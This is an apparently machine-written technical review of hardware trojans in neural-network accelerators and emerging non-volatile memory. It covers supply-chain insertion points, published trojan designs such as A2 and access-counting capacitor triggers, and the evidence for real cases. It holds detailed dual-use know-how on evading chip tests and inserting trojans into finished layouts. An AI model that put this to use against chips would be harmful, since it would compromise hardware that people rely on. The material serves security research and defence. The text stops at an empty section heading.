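# Hardware trojans in neural-network accelerators and non-volatile memory

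## Neural-network chips, non-volatile memory and hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious, hidden change made to a chip during design or manufacture. It usually has a trigger, which detects the condition under which the trojan activates, and a payload, which does the harm. Engineers have long studied such changes in general-purpose processors and in chips that encrypt data. Neural-network accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips built to run neural networks quickly or with little energy, are a newer target.

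An accelerator mostly fetches a network's weights, the numbers set by training, and multiplies them by inputs. Some recent chips store data in emerging non-volatile memory (eNVM), a group of newer memory types that hold data without power by changing a material's resistance, magnetisation or polarisation. Other designs, still mostly experimental, do the multiplication inside eNVM. Both approaches change what can trigger a trojan and what it can damage.

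### What counts as a hardware trojan

A trojan has to get past the tests that manufacturers run on finished chips. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues explain in *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (2023) that the malicious circuit therefore takes up little area, draws negligible power and stays dormant until a rare event sets it off. If the trigger responds to one particular combination of 32 signals, and those signals behaved like coin tosses, a random test would set it off about once in 4.3 billion tries. Signals inside a real chip are less random, but an attacker can pick a combination that ordinary data hardly ever produce.

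*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on accelerators and gives examples of payloads that leak information, flip bits or rewire logic gates to produce wrong outputs, or drain the battery until the device is unusable. It also describes a few trojans that have no trigger and are always on. Ordinary testing would normally expose these, so their designers restrict the payload to certain input images.

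In machine learning, "trojan" often means a backdoor that an attacker trains into a model. The attacker might add doctored examples to the training data so that the model later misclassifies images that carry a small mark. Lee and colleagues call these neural trojans and place them at the software level. The backdoor is in the weights, so it moves with the model to any chip that runs it, whereas a hardware trojan remains in the chip even if the model is replaced.

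An attacker can also induce faults at run time, even in a chip whose manufacturer followed the design exactly. The best-known technique is Rowhammer, in which the attacker accesses certain rows of DRAM, a computer's ordinary main memory, so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, about 20 bit flips took 100 seconds or less. Other techniques include disturbing a chip's clock or supply voltage and aiming a laser at it. In another experiment, on an accelerator built from reconfigurable logic, disturbing 0.1% of the clock cycles was enough to degrade accuracy significantly. A trojan's payload may cause exactly the same errors, but someone with access to the design or the factory, such as a supplier of circuit blocks or a foundry, put the trojan into the circuit beforehand.

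### Weights and activations in a digital accelerator

A neural network works in layers. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result, the neuron's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. For inputs x and weights w, neuron j computes

y_j = f( Σ_i w_ij × x_i )

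and nearly all of the work lies in the sum.

A large network does not fit on the chip, so a digital accelerator holds the weights in separate DRAM. For each layer, it copies a block of weights into a buffer made of SRAM, a faster memory on the chip. The weights and activations then go to an array of arithmetic units, which multiply and add in parallel. The new activations return to the buffer, or to DRAM if the buffer is too small, and the next layer begins. The accelerator follows a fixed schedule, generally without branches that depend on the data. Lee and colleagues point out that an outsider who measures timing can therefore learn little about individual weights. However, the fixed schedule should also allow a malicious circuit inside the chip to find a given layer's data at the same place and the same point in every run.

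Moving all these numbers takes a lot of energy. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that data movement accounts for roughly 70% of the total energy used by GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) attributes this energy use to the physical separation of memory and processor, known as the von Neumann bottleneck. Dense on-chip memory eases the problem for small networks, since the weights no longer have to come from another chip. Computing inside the memory goes further, because the weights then stay where they are.

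### Multiplication inside a crossbar

A crossbar is a grid of memory cells with a wire along every row and every column and one cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, the inverse of resistance, which engineers measure in siemens. When the chip applies a voltage to a row, each cell on that row passes a current equal to the voltage times the cell's conductance. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into the same wire and add up there. The output of column j is therefore

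I_j = Σ_i V_i × G_ij

which is the neuron's sum again, with voltages in place of inputs and conductances in place of weights.

If a column has cells of 10, 20 and 5 microsiemens and their rows receive 0.2, 0 and 0.1 volts, the first cell contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 microamperes. The second contributes nothing because its input is zero, and the third contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 microamperes, for a total column current of 2.5 microamperes. Every other column receives the same three voltages simultaneously, so a grid with 100 columns produces 100 such sums in one step. A conductance cannot be negative, so designers commonly represent a signed weight as the difference between two cells.

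An analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the column turns the 2.5 microamperes into a number that digital logic can use. If the ADC's steps are 0.1 microamperes wide, it outputs 25. If the first cell had a conductance of 10.2 microsiemens instead of 10, the current would be 2.54 microamperes and the ADC would still output 25, so small differences between weights disappear at this stage. Digital circuits then apply the neuron's function and send the result to the rows of the next crossbar, where it sets the input voltages for the next layer.

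In the generic accelerator that Wu and colleagues analysed, the inputs arrive as a series of bits instead of graded voltages. Several columns share one ADC through a switch, because ADCs take up a lot of area. Wu and colleagues cite a figure of over 80% for the ADCs' share of such a system's power, so a power measurement of the whole chip mostly reflects its ADCs.

The converter can also be an integrate-and-fire neuron, a circuit loosely modelled on a nerve cell. The column current charges a capacitor. When the capacitor's voltage crosses a threshold, the circuit emits a short pulse, or spike, discharges the capacitor and starts again. The time between spikes is the capacitance times the voltage swing, divided by the current. With a capacitor of 1 picofarad and a swing of 0.5 volts, the 2.5 microamperes from the worked column produce a spike every 0.2 microseconds. Halving the current halves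 the spike rate, so counting the spikes over a fixed period gives a digital value for the current. In a spiking neural network (SNN), spikes carry information between neurons in their timing or rate. Many SNNs use a leaky version of the neuron, in which the stored charge slowly drains away, so old inputs count for less than recent ones.

### Four kinds of emerging memory

A resistive memory (RRAM) cell has a thin oxide film between two electrodes. One voltage forms a conducting filament through the film, which lowers the cell's resistance, and another voltage breaks the filament, which raises it. To read the cell, the chip applies a voltage too small to disturb the filament and measures the current. RRAM is a kind of memristor, a two-terminal device whose resistance depends on the history of the voltage across it and the current through it. Careful writing can also set the cell to intermediate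 resistances, which lets a crossbar store several bits of a weight in one cell.

The filaments' irregularity causes much of RRAM's variability. In November 2026 the trade site RRAM-Info reported that researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, had mapped filaments in three dimensions by shaving away a 10-nanometre film about 0.1 nanometres at a time. They found that tiny bumps on the lower electrode influence where the filaments form.

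Phase-change memory stores a value in the structure of an alloy, typically of germanium, antimony and tellurium. The alloy conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and poorly when they are disordered. A write current heats the alloy and switches it between the two states. As in RRAM, the value is read by applying a small voltage and measuring the resistance.

Magnetic memory stores data in magnetic tunnel junctions (MTJs), each made of two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator. One layer has a fixed magnetisation, while the magnetisation of the other, the free layer, can change direction. The resistance is low when the two layers point the same way and high when they point in opposite directions. In STT-MRAM, a spin-polarised current above a critical strength switches the free layer, and the direction of the current determines the stored value. Older magnetic memory switches the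 free layer with the magnetic field around a wire. An ordinary MTJ has only two stable resistances, so a weight of several bits needs several cells.

An external magnetic field can also flip the free layer. In *Comprehensive Study of Security and Privacy of Emerging Non-Volatile Memories*, Khan and Ghosh (2021) reproduce a simulation in which a field of 260 oersted was enough, and note that a horseshoe magnet easily produces about that much. Such an attack would count as a run-time fault because it requires no change to the chip.

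Each cell in ferroelectric memory has a capacitor and a transistor, as in DRAM. An electric field pushes atoms in the capacitor's ferroelectric layer into an "up" or "down" position, and they stay there when the power goes off. To read the cell, the chip forces it into a known state and checks for a brief pulse of current, which appears only if the atoms had to move. Reading destroys the stored value, so the chip has to write it back. The capacitor has no steady conductance to multiply by, so the crossbar calculation above applies only to the other three memories.

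### Drift, write current and read margins

The conductance of a cell can change after the chip has written it. If the 10-microsiemens cell in the worked column drifts to 9, the column delivers 2.3 microamperes and the ADC outputs 23 instead of 25. Neural networks tolerate small random errors fairly well, and analogue computing depends on that tolerance, but it does not necessarily protect against changes that an attacker controls. Some trojans also use a gradual change in resistance as their trigger. Sorrentino and colleagues add that materials scientists, who know these effects best, rarely analyse them as ways to attack a chip.

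Khan and Ghosh list high write current as a weakness of all four memories. A large current through shared supply wires briefly lowers the supply voltage or raises the ground voltage, which may cause errors in other operations on the chip. The currents also depend on the data. In measurements on a commercial magnetic memory chip, the read current fell as the number of ones in a byte rose, so measuring the current reveals something about the contents. A physical quantity that reveals what a chip is doing is called a side channel.

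Repeated writing also wears out RRAM and phase-change cells. According to Nordic Semiconductor's *NVM — Non-volatile memory*, part of the datasheet for a chip with RRAM, the processor can read the memory an unlimited number of times but write to it only a limited number of times. This limit suits inference (running a trained network) because the weights rarely change. But an attacker who can force extra writes could wear out the cells.

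The read margin is the gap between the currents that represent different values. Suppose a cell stores one bit as a conductance of either 5 or 20 microsiemens. A read at 0.1 volts gives 0.5 or 2 microamperes, which the sense amplifier, the circuit that distinguishes the currents, can easily tell apart. If the same range has to hold the 16 levels of a 4-bit weight, neighbouring levels are 1 microsiemens apart and their currents differ by only 0.1 microamperes. A disturbance too small to affect the one-bit read can then make the chip misread the weight. Lee and colleagues cite trojans whose payloads exploit such margins in memories that compute, either by shifting internal voltages until the sense amplifier fails or by making the supply rails bounce during reads and writes.

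### Sneak paths and the access transistor

In a crossbar that contains only wires and cells, current can also take unintended routes, called sneak paths. Suppose the chip reads a cell with a conductance of 5 microsiemens by applying 0.2 volts to its row and measuring the current in its column, with all the other wires disconnected. The cell passes 1 microampere. But current can also leave the row through a neighbouring cell, run along that cell's column, cross a second cell into another row and reach the measured column through a third. If those three cells each have a conductance of 20 microsiemens, their combined conductance is about 6.7 microsiemens, and they add 1.3 microamperes, which more than doubles the reading. A large grid contains many such paths.

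The usual remedy is an access transistor in series with every memory cell. A control wire switches on the transistors in the selected rows, and the transistors in the other rows block the unintended current path. The transistor makes each cell larger, and some storage designs use a diode instead.

Sneak paths are a security risk because their stray current can alter stored weights as well as spoil readings. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research in which an attacker altered weights by choosing inputs that drove leakage current through a crossbar. That attack needs no trojan, and gating transistors can mitigate it.

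### How far eNVM has reached inference products

Manufacturers have sold eNVM as separate memory chips for years, and in 2021 Khan and Ghosh named magnetic, resistive, phase-change and ferroelectric examples. Inference chips that use eNVM came later. As of late 2026, companies offer microcontrollers that combine eNVM for storage with an ordinary digital accelerator, but chips that compute inside RRAM are used only for evaluation and research.

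Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, was early to adopt magnetic memory. In July 2025 it introduced the RA8P1, a microcontroller with embedded magnetic memory and a neural processing unit (Renesas, 2025). According to TechInsights' *Renesas RA8P1 Integrates MRAM, Elevating Edge AI*, the chip has up to 1 MB of magnetic memory, and by August 2025 initial production quantities were available at $16.61 each in orders of a thousand.

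Nordic Semiconductor, a Norwegian company, publishes enough documentation to follow the weights through one of its chips, the nRF54LM20B. The chip has 2,036 KB of RRAM and a neural processing unit named Axon, according to the company's datasheet, *nRF54LM20A*. Nordic's *Axon integration* explains that the compiled model sits in non-volatile memory and that a shared buffer holds the inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Axon runs models with 8-bit integers and fetches data with little help from the main processor, according to Nordic's *AXONS — Neural processing unit*. The RRAM only stores bits, and digital logic does the multiplying. A development kit was on sale in March 2026, and the company expected volume production in the second quarter of that year, according to Nordic's *nRF54LM20B SoC wins product prize at Embedded World 2026* (2026).

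STMicroelectronics announced the Stellar P3E, an automotive microcontroller with a neural accelerator and phase-change memory, and planned to start production in the fourth quarter of 2026. The chip is weaker evidence that weights have moved into eNVM, because STMicroelectronics' *Stellar P3E, 1st automotive MCU with an Neural-ART* describes the 19.5 MB of phase-change memory as dedicated to code. SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech have taped out another design with magnetic memory, meaning they have handed the finished layout to the factory, according to MRAM-Info's *SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech succesfully tape out a next-gen Edge AI SoC*.

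Computing inside RRAM has a longer record in the laboratory than on the market. NeuRRAM, a research chip from 2022, was the first compute-in-memory chip to run a broad range of AI tasks in hardware and not just in simulation, according to Stanford Engineering's *Engineers present new chip ramps AI computing efficiency*. TetraMem, a company in San Jose, California, wants to sell such chips. In May 2026 it announced that its MLX200, made by TSMC in a 22-nanometre process, had passed initial validation in silicon, and promised evaluation kits for the second half of the year. Synopsys' *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge*, an interview with TetraMem, mentions a 22-nanometre TetraMem chip with only 4 MB of RRAM crossbars, which suits tiny voice and vision models but not large language models.

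TetraMem's next chip, the MLX300, reached tape-out in October 2026. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, gives its capacity as up to 64 million 4-bit weights, or 32 MB, and its efficiency target as more than 50 to 80 trillion operations per second per watt. Tape-out comes before manufacture, so there was no chip yet on which to measure efficiency. TetraMem also built an experimental chip with the memory maker SK hynix and the University of Southern California. *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (Shilov, 2026) reports that this chip achieved promising energy efficiency, but that its makers did not demonstrate its full potential.

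Some analogue accelerators use flash memory instead of the newer memories. Mythic, which makes analogue processors, chose a flash-based technology for its next generation, according to Microchip Technology's *Mythic selects memBrain technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026).

RRAM-Info reported that in October 2026 two customers of Weebit Nano, a company that licenses RRAM technology, were testing working chips with embedded RRAM ahead of production in 2027. In November the company launched a hardware kit for in-memory computing, which Turudic (2026), in *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026*, describes as a product for AI researchers. Its 32-by-32 crossbar has an access transistor in each of its 1,024 cells. The array is far smaller than a commercial accelerator, but researchers who study trojans have rarely had even that much hardware. Wu and colleagues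 simulated their accelerator in 2023 because they found no openly available commercial design, and most published work on trojans in eNVM also relies on simulation.

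## How malicious circuitry gets into a chip

Few companies make an entire chip themselves. An accelerator's designer usually licenses some circuit blocks from other firms, uses bought software to turn the design into a layout, and pays a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) to produce it. Each party receives the design in a different form, which determines what it could change and how much of the design it would have to work out first.

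*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. It concludes that an attacker can insert a trojan circuit only during design, integration (when engineers combine their own blocks with purchased ones) or manufacturing. People who handle the chip after packaging can still activate a trojan, load harmful software or swap the chip for another, but they cannot add transistors to it.

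### From licensed blocks to a layout

Licensed blocks often arrive as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes a digital circuit before it is turned into gates and layout. The supplier of a memory controller, for example, knows which signals its block will receive and can hide extra logic in the block without seeing the rest of the chip. The buyer can simulate the block and, unless the supplier has encrypted it, read the code, but has no clean copy to compare it with. Simulation reveals a trojan only if it happens to produce the trigger condition.

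A rogue engineer on the design team may be able to edit the RTL of the whole chip. This attacker knows what the signals do and often which tests the team will run, so it is comparatively easy to choose a trigger that those tests miss. Later stages carry the trojan into the layout, so tools that compare the layout with the RTL find no discrepancy. The main obstacle is review by other engineers. Wu and colleagues warn that malicious code inserted this early might stand out during design verification.

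Synthesis software then converts the RTL into a netlist, which lists the gates and their connections, and other software arranges the gates and wires into a layout. A tampered tool could add gates during either step without the design team's knowledge. The attacker would have to program the tool to recognise a worthwhile target in a design they may never have seen. An independent tool that checks whether the netlist still matches the RTL could catch the added gates.

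Some companies outsource the layout to a back-end house. Its engineers work from a netlist in which signals still have meaningful names, so they can find a target quickly. The designer can check the returned layout, but in *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues consider such checks extremely unlikely to reveal a small analogue circuit unless the checker already knows about the attack.

### From masks to delivery

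The foundry receives a file that describes each layer of the chip as polygons. Its staff prepare the file and use it to make masks, the patterned plates that project each layer onto the silicon. A single employee could alter the file at this point. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, add that an outsider could do the same by intercepting the file or breaking into the foundry's storage. The polygons have no signal names, so the attacker has to reconstruct a netlist and work out which wires matter. But the designer's own checks are over by then, and only tests of the finished chip or physical inspection could reveal the change.

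An attacker who controls the fabrication process can also change the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Yang and colleagues describe earlier trojans that used doping to fix a transistor's input at 0 or 1. These trojans add no gates or wires, so finding one requires stripping the chip layer by layer and imaging it with an electron microscope. But changing the doping only alters existing circuits, so a sophisticated trigger is hard to build.

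Testers apply inputs to the finished chips and compare the outputs with the specification. They cannot add a circuit, but a dishonest tester could pass an infected chip, so Rekhi and colleagues count testing as a security-critical stage. After testing, someone loads the chip's keys and software, and possibly its weights if it is an accelerator with eNVM. That person could edit the weights without changing the circuit.

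Attackers can also tamper with hardware during delivery. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from 2013 onwards described how the US National Security Agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers and installed implants in their firmware. This is the best-documented tampering of its kind, but it did not alter the circuits of the equipment's chips.

### Which attacker researchers assume

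Published attacks differ in who inserts the trojan and who benefits from it.

| Attacker | Controls | Knows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue designer | RTL or netlist | What the signals do, and often the planned tests | Review by colleagues |
| Malicious foundry or foundry employee | Layout file, masks and possibly the process | The polygons and the cell library, but no signal names | Finding the target and fitting the trojan in |
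| Supplier of both model and chip | Circuit and weights | Both, so the trigger can suit the model | A customer may retrain or replace the model |
| Second party who activates the trojan | Inputs to the finished product | The activation code | Getting access to an infected product |

Wu and colleagues combine two of these attackers. Someone in the supply chain inserts the trojan, and someone who buys the product or works for a company that runs models on it activates the trojan after sale. The two do not have to cooperate, because the first could publish the activation code. Neither needs to know the weights in advance, but Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's structure, such as its number of layers. This is plausible because many commercial services use well-known networks.

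Rekhi and colleagues rate the danger of collusion from 0 to 10. A designer, an integrator and a manufacturer working together score 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The researchers consider the designer the strongest attacker because designers know the circuit well enough to choose a very rare trigger. A manufacturer has to add hardware to the layout, which makes the trojan easier to detect. The scores rank severity but do not measure risk. The argument about manufacturers also depends on how much hardware they have to add, and experiments with real chips suggest that it can be very little.

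### The A2 analogue trojan

A digital trigger that waits for a long run of rare events needs a counter, which takes up many gates. In A2, Yang and colleagues replaced the counter with a capacitor. Each time a chosen wire switches on and off, the trigger charges a small capacitor, C_unit, to the supply voltage V_DD and then connects it to a larger one, C_main. If the larger capacitor was at voltage V_0, its voltage rises by

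ΔV = C_unit × (V_DD − V_0) / (C_unit + C_main)

If the supply is 1 volt and the small capacitor accounts for a tenth of the total capacitance, the first three steps add 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 volts, and the voltage passes 0.5 volts on the seventh step. In the real circuit, charge also leaks away constantly, so only rapid, sustained switching pushes the voltage past the threshold and activates the payload. When the switching stops, the trigger resets within microseconds. Some eNVM triggers also accumulate repeated events, but they can keep their state without power.

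Yang and colleagues put A2 into an OR1200, a small open-source processor, and had the chip made in a 65-nanometre process. They connected the trigger to the signal that reports a division by zero and the payload to the bit that gives a program full control of the processor. An ordinary program could then take control by repeatedly dividing by zero. Another version, which changed a different control bit, required the program to alternate between two types of division. Both versions worked on all ten chips at all six test temperatures, from −25 to 100 °C. None of the five benchmark programs run at the same temperatures triggered either version.

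The researchers also measured the triggers separately from the processor. The smaller one fired after an average of 7.4 cycles when its input switched at 120 megahertz. At about 11 megahertz the average rose to 11.6 cycles, and the trigger did not fire on two of the ten chips. An attacker therefore has to find a wire that almost never switches in normal use but that a malicious program can switch very fast. In simulations of one benchmark, about 3% of the processor's wires had almost no activity, though not all of them would be easy for an attacker to control.

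A2 occupied less than 0.08% of the chip's area. Its trigger was about the size of one or two cells, while a digital counter with a similar function would have needed 91. In simulation, the trigger drew at most 0.5 microwatts. The processor drew from 6.2 milliwatts on standby to 23.7 milliwatts in the most demanding benchmark, so the trigger's consumption would be indistinguishable from normal fluctuations.

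Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker at the foundry, but they had chosen the processor and produced its netlist themselves, so their knowledge was closer to that of a back-end house. They argue that a foundry attacker could gain the missing knowledge by extracting a netlist and simulating programs on it, and they found the privilege bit in a netlist without meaningful names.

### Insertion into a finished layout

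In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) more directly tested the task a lone foundry employee would face, adding a trojan to a finished layout. They used the engineering change order, a standard feature of commercial design software that lets designers make small corrections late in a project. A layout always has gaps between its gates because the wires need room, and designers fill these gaps with inactive cells. The software replaced some of these cells with the trojan and left the original gates where they were.

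Their 65-nanometre chip contained four encryption circuits, each with its own trojan. When an encryption finishes, the trojan leaks the key two bits at a time by running an oscillator at one of four speeds. The oscillator draws a different current at each speed, so an attacker who measures the chip's supply current can read the bits. The encryption still works correctly, so a test that only compares outputs would find nothing wrong.

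Extracting the netlist took 17 minutes, estimating the chip's speed and power took 48, and inserting all four trojans took 6. The total was 1 hour and 11 minutes, compared with 5 hours and 9 minutes to produce the original layout. This total excludes the time an attacker needs to find the wires that carry the key, which varies with expertise. The employee would have to work quickly because a foundry has limited time to prepare a customer's layout, and the attack would have to be finished before mask-making begins.

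Perez and Pagliarini loaded a known key and checked whether its first eight bits appeared in the current. The attack succeeded on all 25 chips, despite large differences in leakage current between them. It came closest to failing in the fastest and largest encryption circuit, where the software had to scatter the trojan's gates over a wide area and the current levels differed by about 60 microamperes instead of the planned 200. The four levels were still easy to tell apart on any single chip.

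Stripping the chip layer by layer would probably expose this trojan, but Perez and Pagliarini note that chipmakers do not normally do this. A specialised power test might also detect the regular rise in current after each encryption, although a rarer trigger would make that harder.

The attacker in this experiment could recognise one type of encryption circuit by its regular structure. Accelerators also contain large regular arrays of arithmetic units or memory cells, so a foundry employee could probably locate them in a similar way. Finding the signals that correspond to a particular input image may be harder. Neither this chip nor A2 was an accelerator, so the two experiments provide evidence about insertion and triggering, but little about the damage a trojan could do to a neural network.

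### Standard cells that look alike

Designers build digital circuits from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made gates and other small circuits. Dorschel and colleagues examined whether an attacker could replace a cell with another of the same width that looks identical but computes something different. Such a swap adds no hardware, and it needs no new wiring if the connections are in the same places.

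Dorschel and colleagues used electron-microscope images of four real chips, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Puschner and colleagues had published the images in 2023 after an exercise in finding altered cells. The images show the chips from the back, with the vias (vertical metal connections) visible as bright dots. Dorschel and colleagues combined 50 images of each cell type to remove noise, then calculated what share of the dots in two cell types coincided. A score of 1 means the dot patterns are identical. One pair scored 0.75 because 12 of 16 dots matched.

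The 28-nanometre library had five pairs of cells with different functions and a score of 1. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the closest pair in the 65-nanometre library scored 0.97. Many of the look-alikes were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. The average score was also higher at 28 nanometres (0.50) than in the older processes (0.35 to 0.37). Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to grow as features shrink, but with only one library for each size, some of the difference may come from how the individual libraries were drawn.

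To show what a swap could do, the researchers prepared layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor. Three substitutions at 65 nanometres, or two at 28, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They confirmed that the layouts met the manufacturing rules but never had the chips made, so this result is weaker evidence than the measurements on A2 or the encryption chip. The trojan also has no trigger, so any test that attempts a forbidden operation would expose it. Adding a trigger would take many more substitutions.

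Designers can protect themselves by not using these cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. An attacker at the foundry could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Dorschel and colleagues did not examine whether electrical tests would detect the swaps. They note that more expensive imaging, which makes doping visible, might distinguish some of the look-alikes.

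### Reported cases

Researchers carried out all of these experiments openly. Evidence of secret tampering with commercial chips is much thinner.

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA, a chip whose logic the customer configures after purchase. The backdoor let an attacker access sensitive information on the chip and modify it. Others attributed the access to a software problem rather than sabotage. The case is good evidence that a chip in sensitive use can have an undocumented way in, but it does not establish that someone in the supply chain altered the design without the manufacturer's knowledge.

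A 2018 Bloomberg report alleged that Chinese spies had placed tiny components on server boards made in China and had reached almost 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon. Both companies and the board maker, Supermicro, strongly disputed the story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt the denials, and no technical evidence ever emerged. The report therefore does not establish that an attack took place. Even if the story were true, it would concern extra parts on a circuit board, not a trojan inside a chip.

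The most prominent allegation about an AI accelerator concerns the H20, which Nvidia developed for China to comply with US export restrictions. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said unnamed US experts had reported that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling its chips was mature. A bill to require security mechanisms against smuggling had been before Congress since May but had not advanced as of August 2025.

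Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The summons establishes that a government raised the concern, but not that the H20 contains a backdoor. Nvidia denied the allegation, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* adds that a hard-wired kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. However, Nvidia is an interested party, and its denial does not allow outsiders to check the chip. A shutdown function that Nvidia had designed itself would also differ from a trojan added at a foundry, because comparing the chip with Nvidia's own layout would not reveal it.

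As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of a confirmed hardware trojan in a deployed neural-network accelerator. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a well-made trojan passes ordinary tests and few buyers have the equipment or the original layout needed to look for one.

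## Triggers built from non-volatile memory

A2's trigger could fire after a few events because its designers connected it to a wire that almost never switches in normal use. Memory has few such wires, because programs read and write it constantly and factory tests visit every address. Swaroop Ghosh and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University have therefore designed triggers that count accesses to one chosen address and fire only after a large number. These triggers store the count either as charge on a capacitor or in the resistance of an RRAM cell.

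### Why a trigger counts accesses

A simpler trojan could fire as soon as a program writes a particular value to a particular address. *Hardware Trojans in Emerging Non-Volatile Memories* (Khan, Nagarajan and Ghosh, 2019) argues that a test might set off such a trojan by chance. Its example pattern fixes four bits of a byte, three as 1 and one as 0. A random byte matches this pattern one time in 16, so a test that wrote 20 random bytes to the chosen address would have a 72% chance of matching it at least once. A longer pattern would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. A trigger that counts matches before firing is safer for the attacker because a few accidental matches have no visible effect.

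The standard test for memories, the march test, steps through all the addresses and performs a short, fixed sequence of reads and writes at each. Thousands of accesses to every address would take much longer. Nagarajan, Khan and Ghosh (2019), in *ENTT*, estimate the time for a 4 MB RRAM cache with four banks of 16,384 addresses. If the tester accesses each address 3,500 times and each access takes 10 nanoseconds, the test lasts

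4 × 16,384 × 3,500 × 10 ns ≈ 2.3 s

Manufacturers typically spend two to three seconds on all the tests of a chip, so this one would take up most or all of that time. A tester that could exercise all four banks at once would need only about 0.6 seconds. But if the trigger also requires a data pattern, the tester has to repeat the procedure for each possible pattern.

Counting memory accesses also makes the attack harder to notice after the chip is sold. A security routine could look for the repeated divisions by zero that activate A2, but Khan, De and Ghosh (2019) argue in *RF-Trojan* that tracking every memory address is nearly impossible.

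The attacker's program must reach the chosen address reliably. According to Khan and Ghosh (2020), in *Assuring Security and Reliability of Emerging Non-Volatile Memories*, this makes the triggers suitable for the L1 cache, the small, fast memory inside a processor core. Further from the core, the system translates a program's addresses into physical ones, so the attacker does not know which physical location the program is using. Caches also handle most repeated accesses before they reach main memory. L1 caches are normally made of SRAM, so the accesses that activate the trigger may be to a different memory from the one the payload damages.

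### Counting with a capacitor

The trigger that Khan, Nagarajan and Ghosh designed has two inputs: the signal that selects the chosen address, and a voltage that appears when a program writes the right data. A small logic circuit can produce this voltage by checking a few data lines, and so can the memory's own write current. Writing a full word of magnetic memory draws about 50 to 100 milliamperes, which briefly raises the local ground voltage by up to 350 millivolts, depending on the data.

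When both inputs are present, a little charge tunnels through a very thin oxide onto the capacitor. As in A2, the charge leaks away between events, so the writes have to follow each other quickly. The trigger fires when its output reaches 0.5 volts. Stray current from the surrounding transistors also charges the capacitor, but in simulation this current alone raised the voltage to only 180 millivolts, too little to fire the trigger, even with the data input permanently on.

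The number of accesses needed is roughly

N ≈ C × V / q

where C is the capacitance, V is the voltage the capacitor has to reach, and q is the charge that each access adds after leakage. A large capacitor therefore makes accidental activation unlikely but takes up more of the chip. In the simulations, a capacitor of 1 picofarad required about 14,500 writes. With 10 femtofarads, a hundredth of that capacitance, 26 writes were enough, and a test could plausibly perform that many.

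The abstract gives a third number, 1,956 writes. Khan and colleagues repeat it when they discuss testing, but do not state the capacitance or voltages behind it. The group's later comparisons, including one from 2022, list 260 writes for the same trigger. *ENTT* explains that this figure assumes a capacitor of about 100 femtofarads. The figure is ten times the count at 10 femtofarads, as the formula predicts. By the same formula, 1 picofarad should need only 2,600 writes, so the simulation that gave 14,500 probably differed in more than capacitor size.

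The attacker can pause between bursts of writes. In simulation, the trigger still fired when the attacker wrote for 10 microseconds and then paused for 2 to 6 microseconds, although it needed more writes. Longer pauses let the charge leak away. The same leakage ends the attack after the writing stops. In one simulation, the attacker wrote for 16 microseconds and the trigger then stayed on for about 52 microseconds. An extra transistor in the leakage path extended this to as much as 1.1 milliseconds. The attacker can also switch that transistor on to drain the capacitor and end the attack early.

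*TrappeD* (Nagarajan, De and colleagues, 2020) adapted the design to count every access to the chosen address, whatever the data. With a 20-femtofarad capacitor, the trigger fired after 1,837 accesses, or about 20 microseconds at one access every 11 nanoseconds. With 5 femtofarads it needed 464 accesses, and a similar circuit for switching the trojan off needed 92 with about 1 femtofarad. These counts are almost exactly proportional to the capacitance. If the voltage on the 20-femtofarad capacitor has to rise by 0.5 volts, each access adds a net charge of only about 34 electrons, so small changes in leakage could greatly affect the trigger.

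The new version also has a latch, a one-bit storage circuit that keeps the payload on until the attacker resets the latch through another address. Without it, the attack would end after about 164 microseconds. The trigger fired in simulations from −10 to 90 °C and across the expected range of manufacturing variation. However, *TrappeD* gives two different figures for the lowest number of accesses needed to fire the trigger under these conditions, 68 in the text and 1,502 in the results table. An extended memory test might access an address 68 times, but is unlikely to access it 1,502 times.

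*TrappeD* and *RF-Trojan* also present programs that use the trigger. The first runs on an emulated version of RocketChip, an open-source processor design, and the second in gem5, a software simulator of computer systems. In both, the researchers replaced the capacitor with a few lines of code that count to 1,837. This shows that an ordinary program can access one address enough times, but it does not test the analogue circuit. The program in *RF-Trojan* reads the address in a loop, while the circuit that Khan and colleagues describe responds to writes of a particular value.

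### Counting with an RRAM cell

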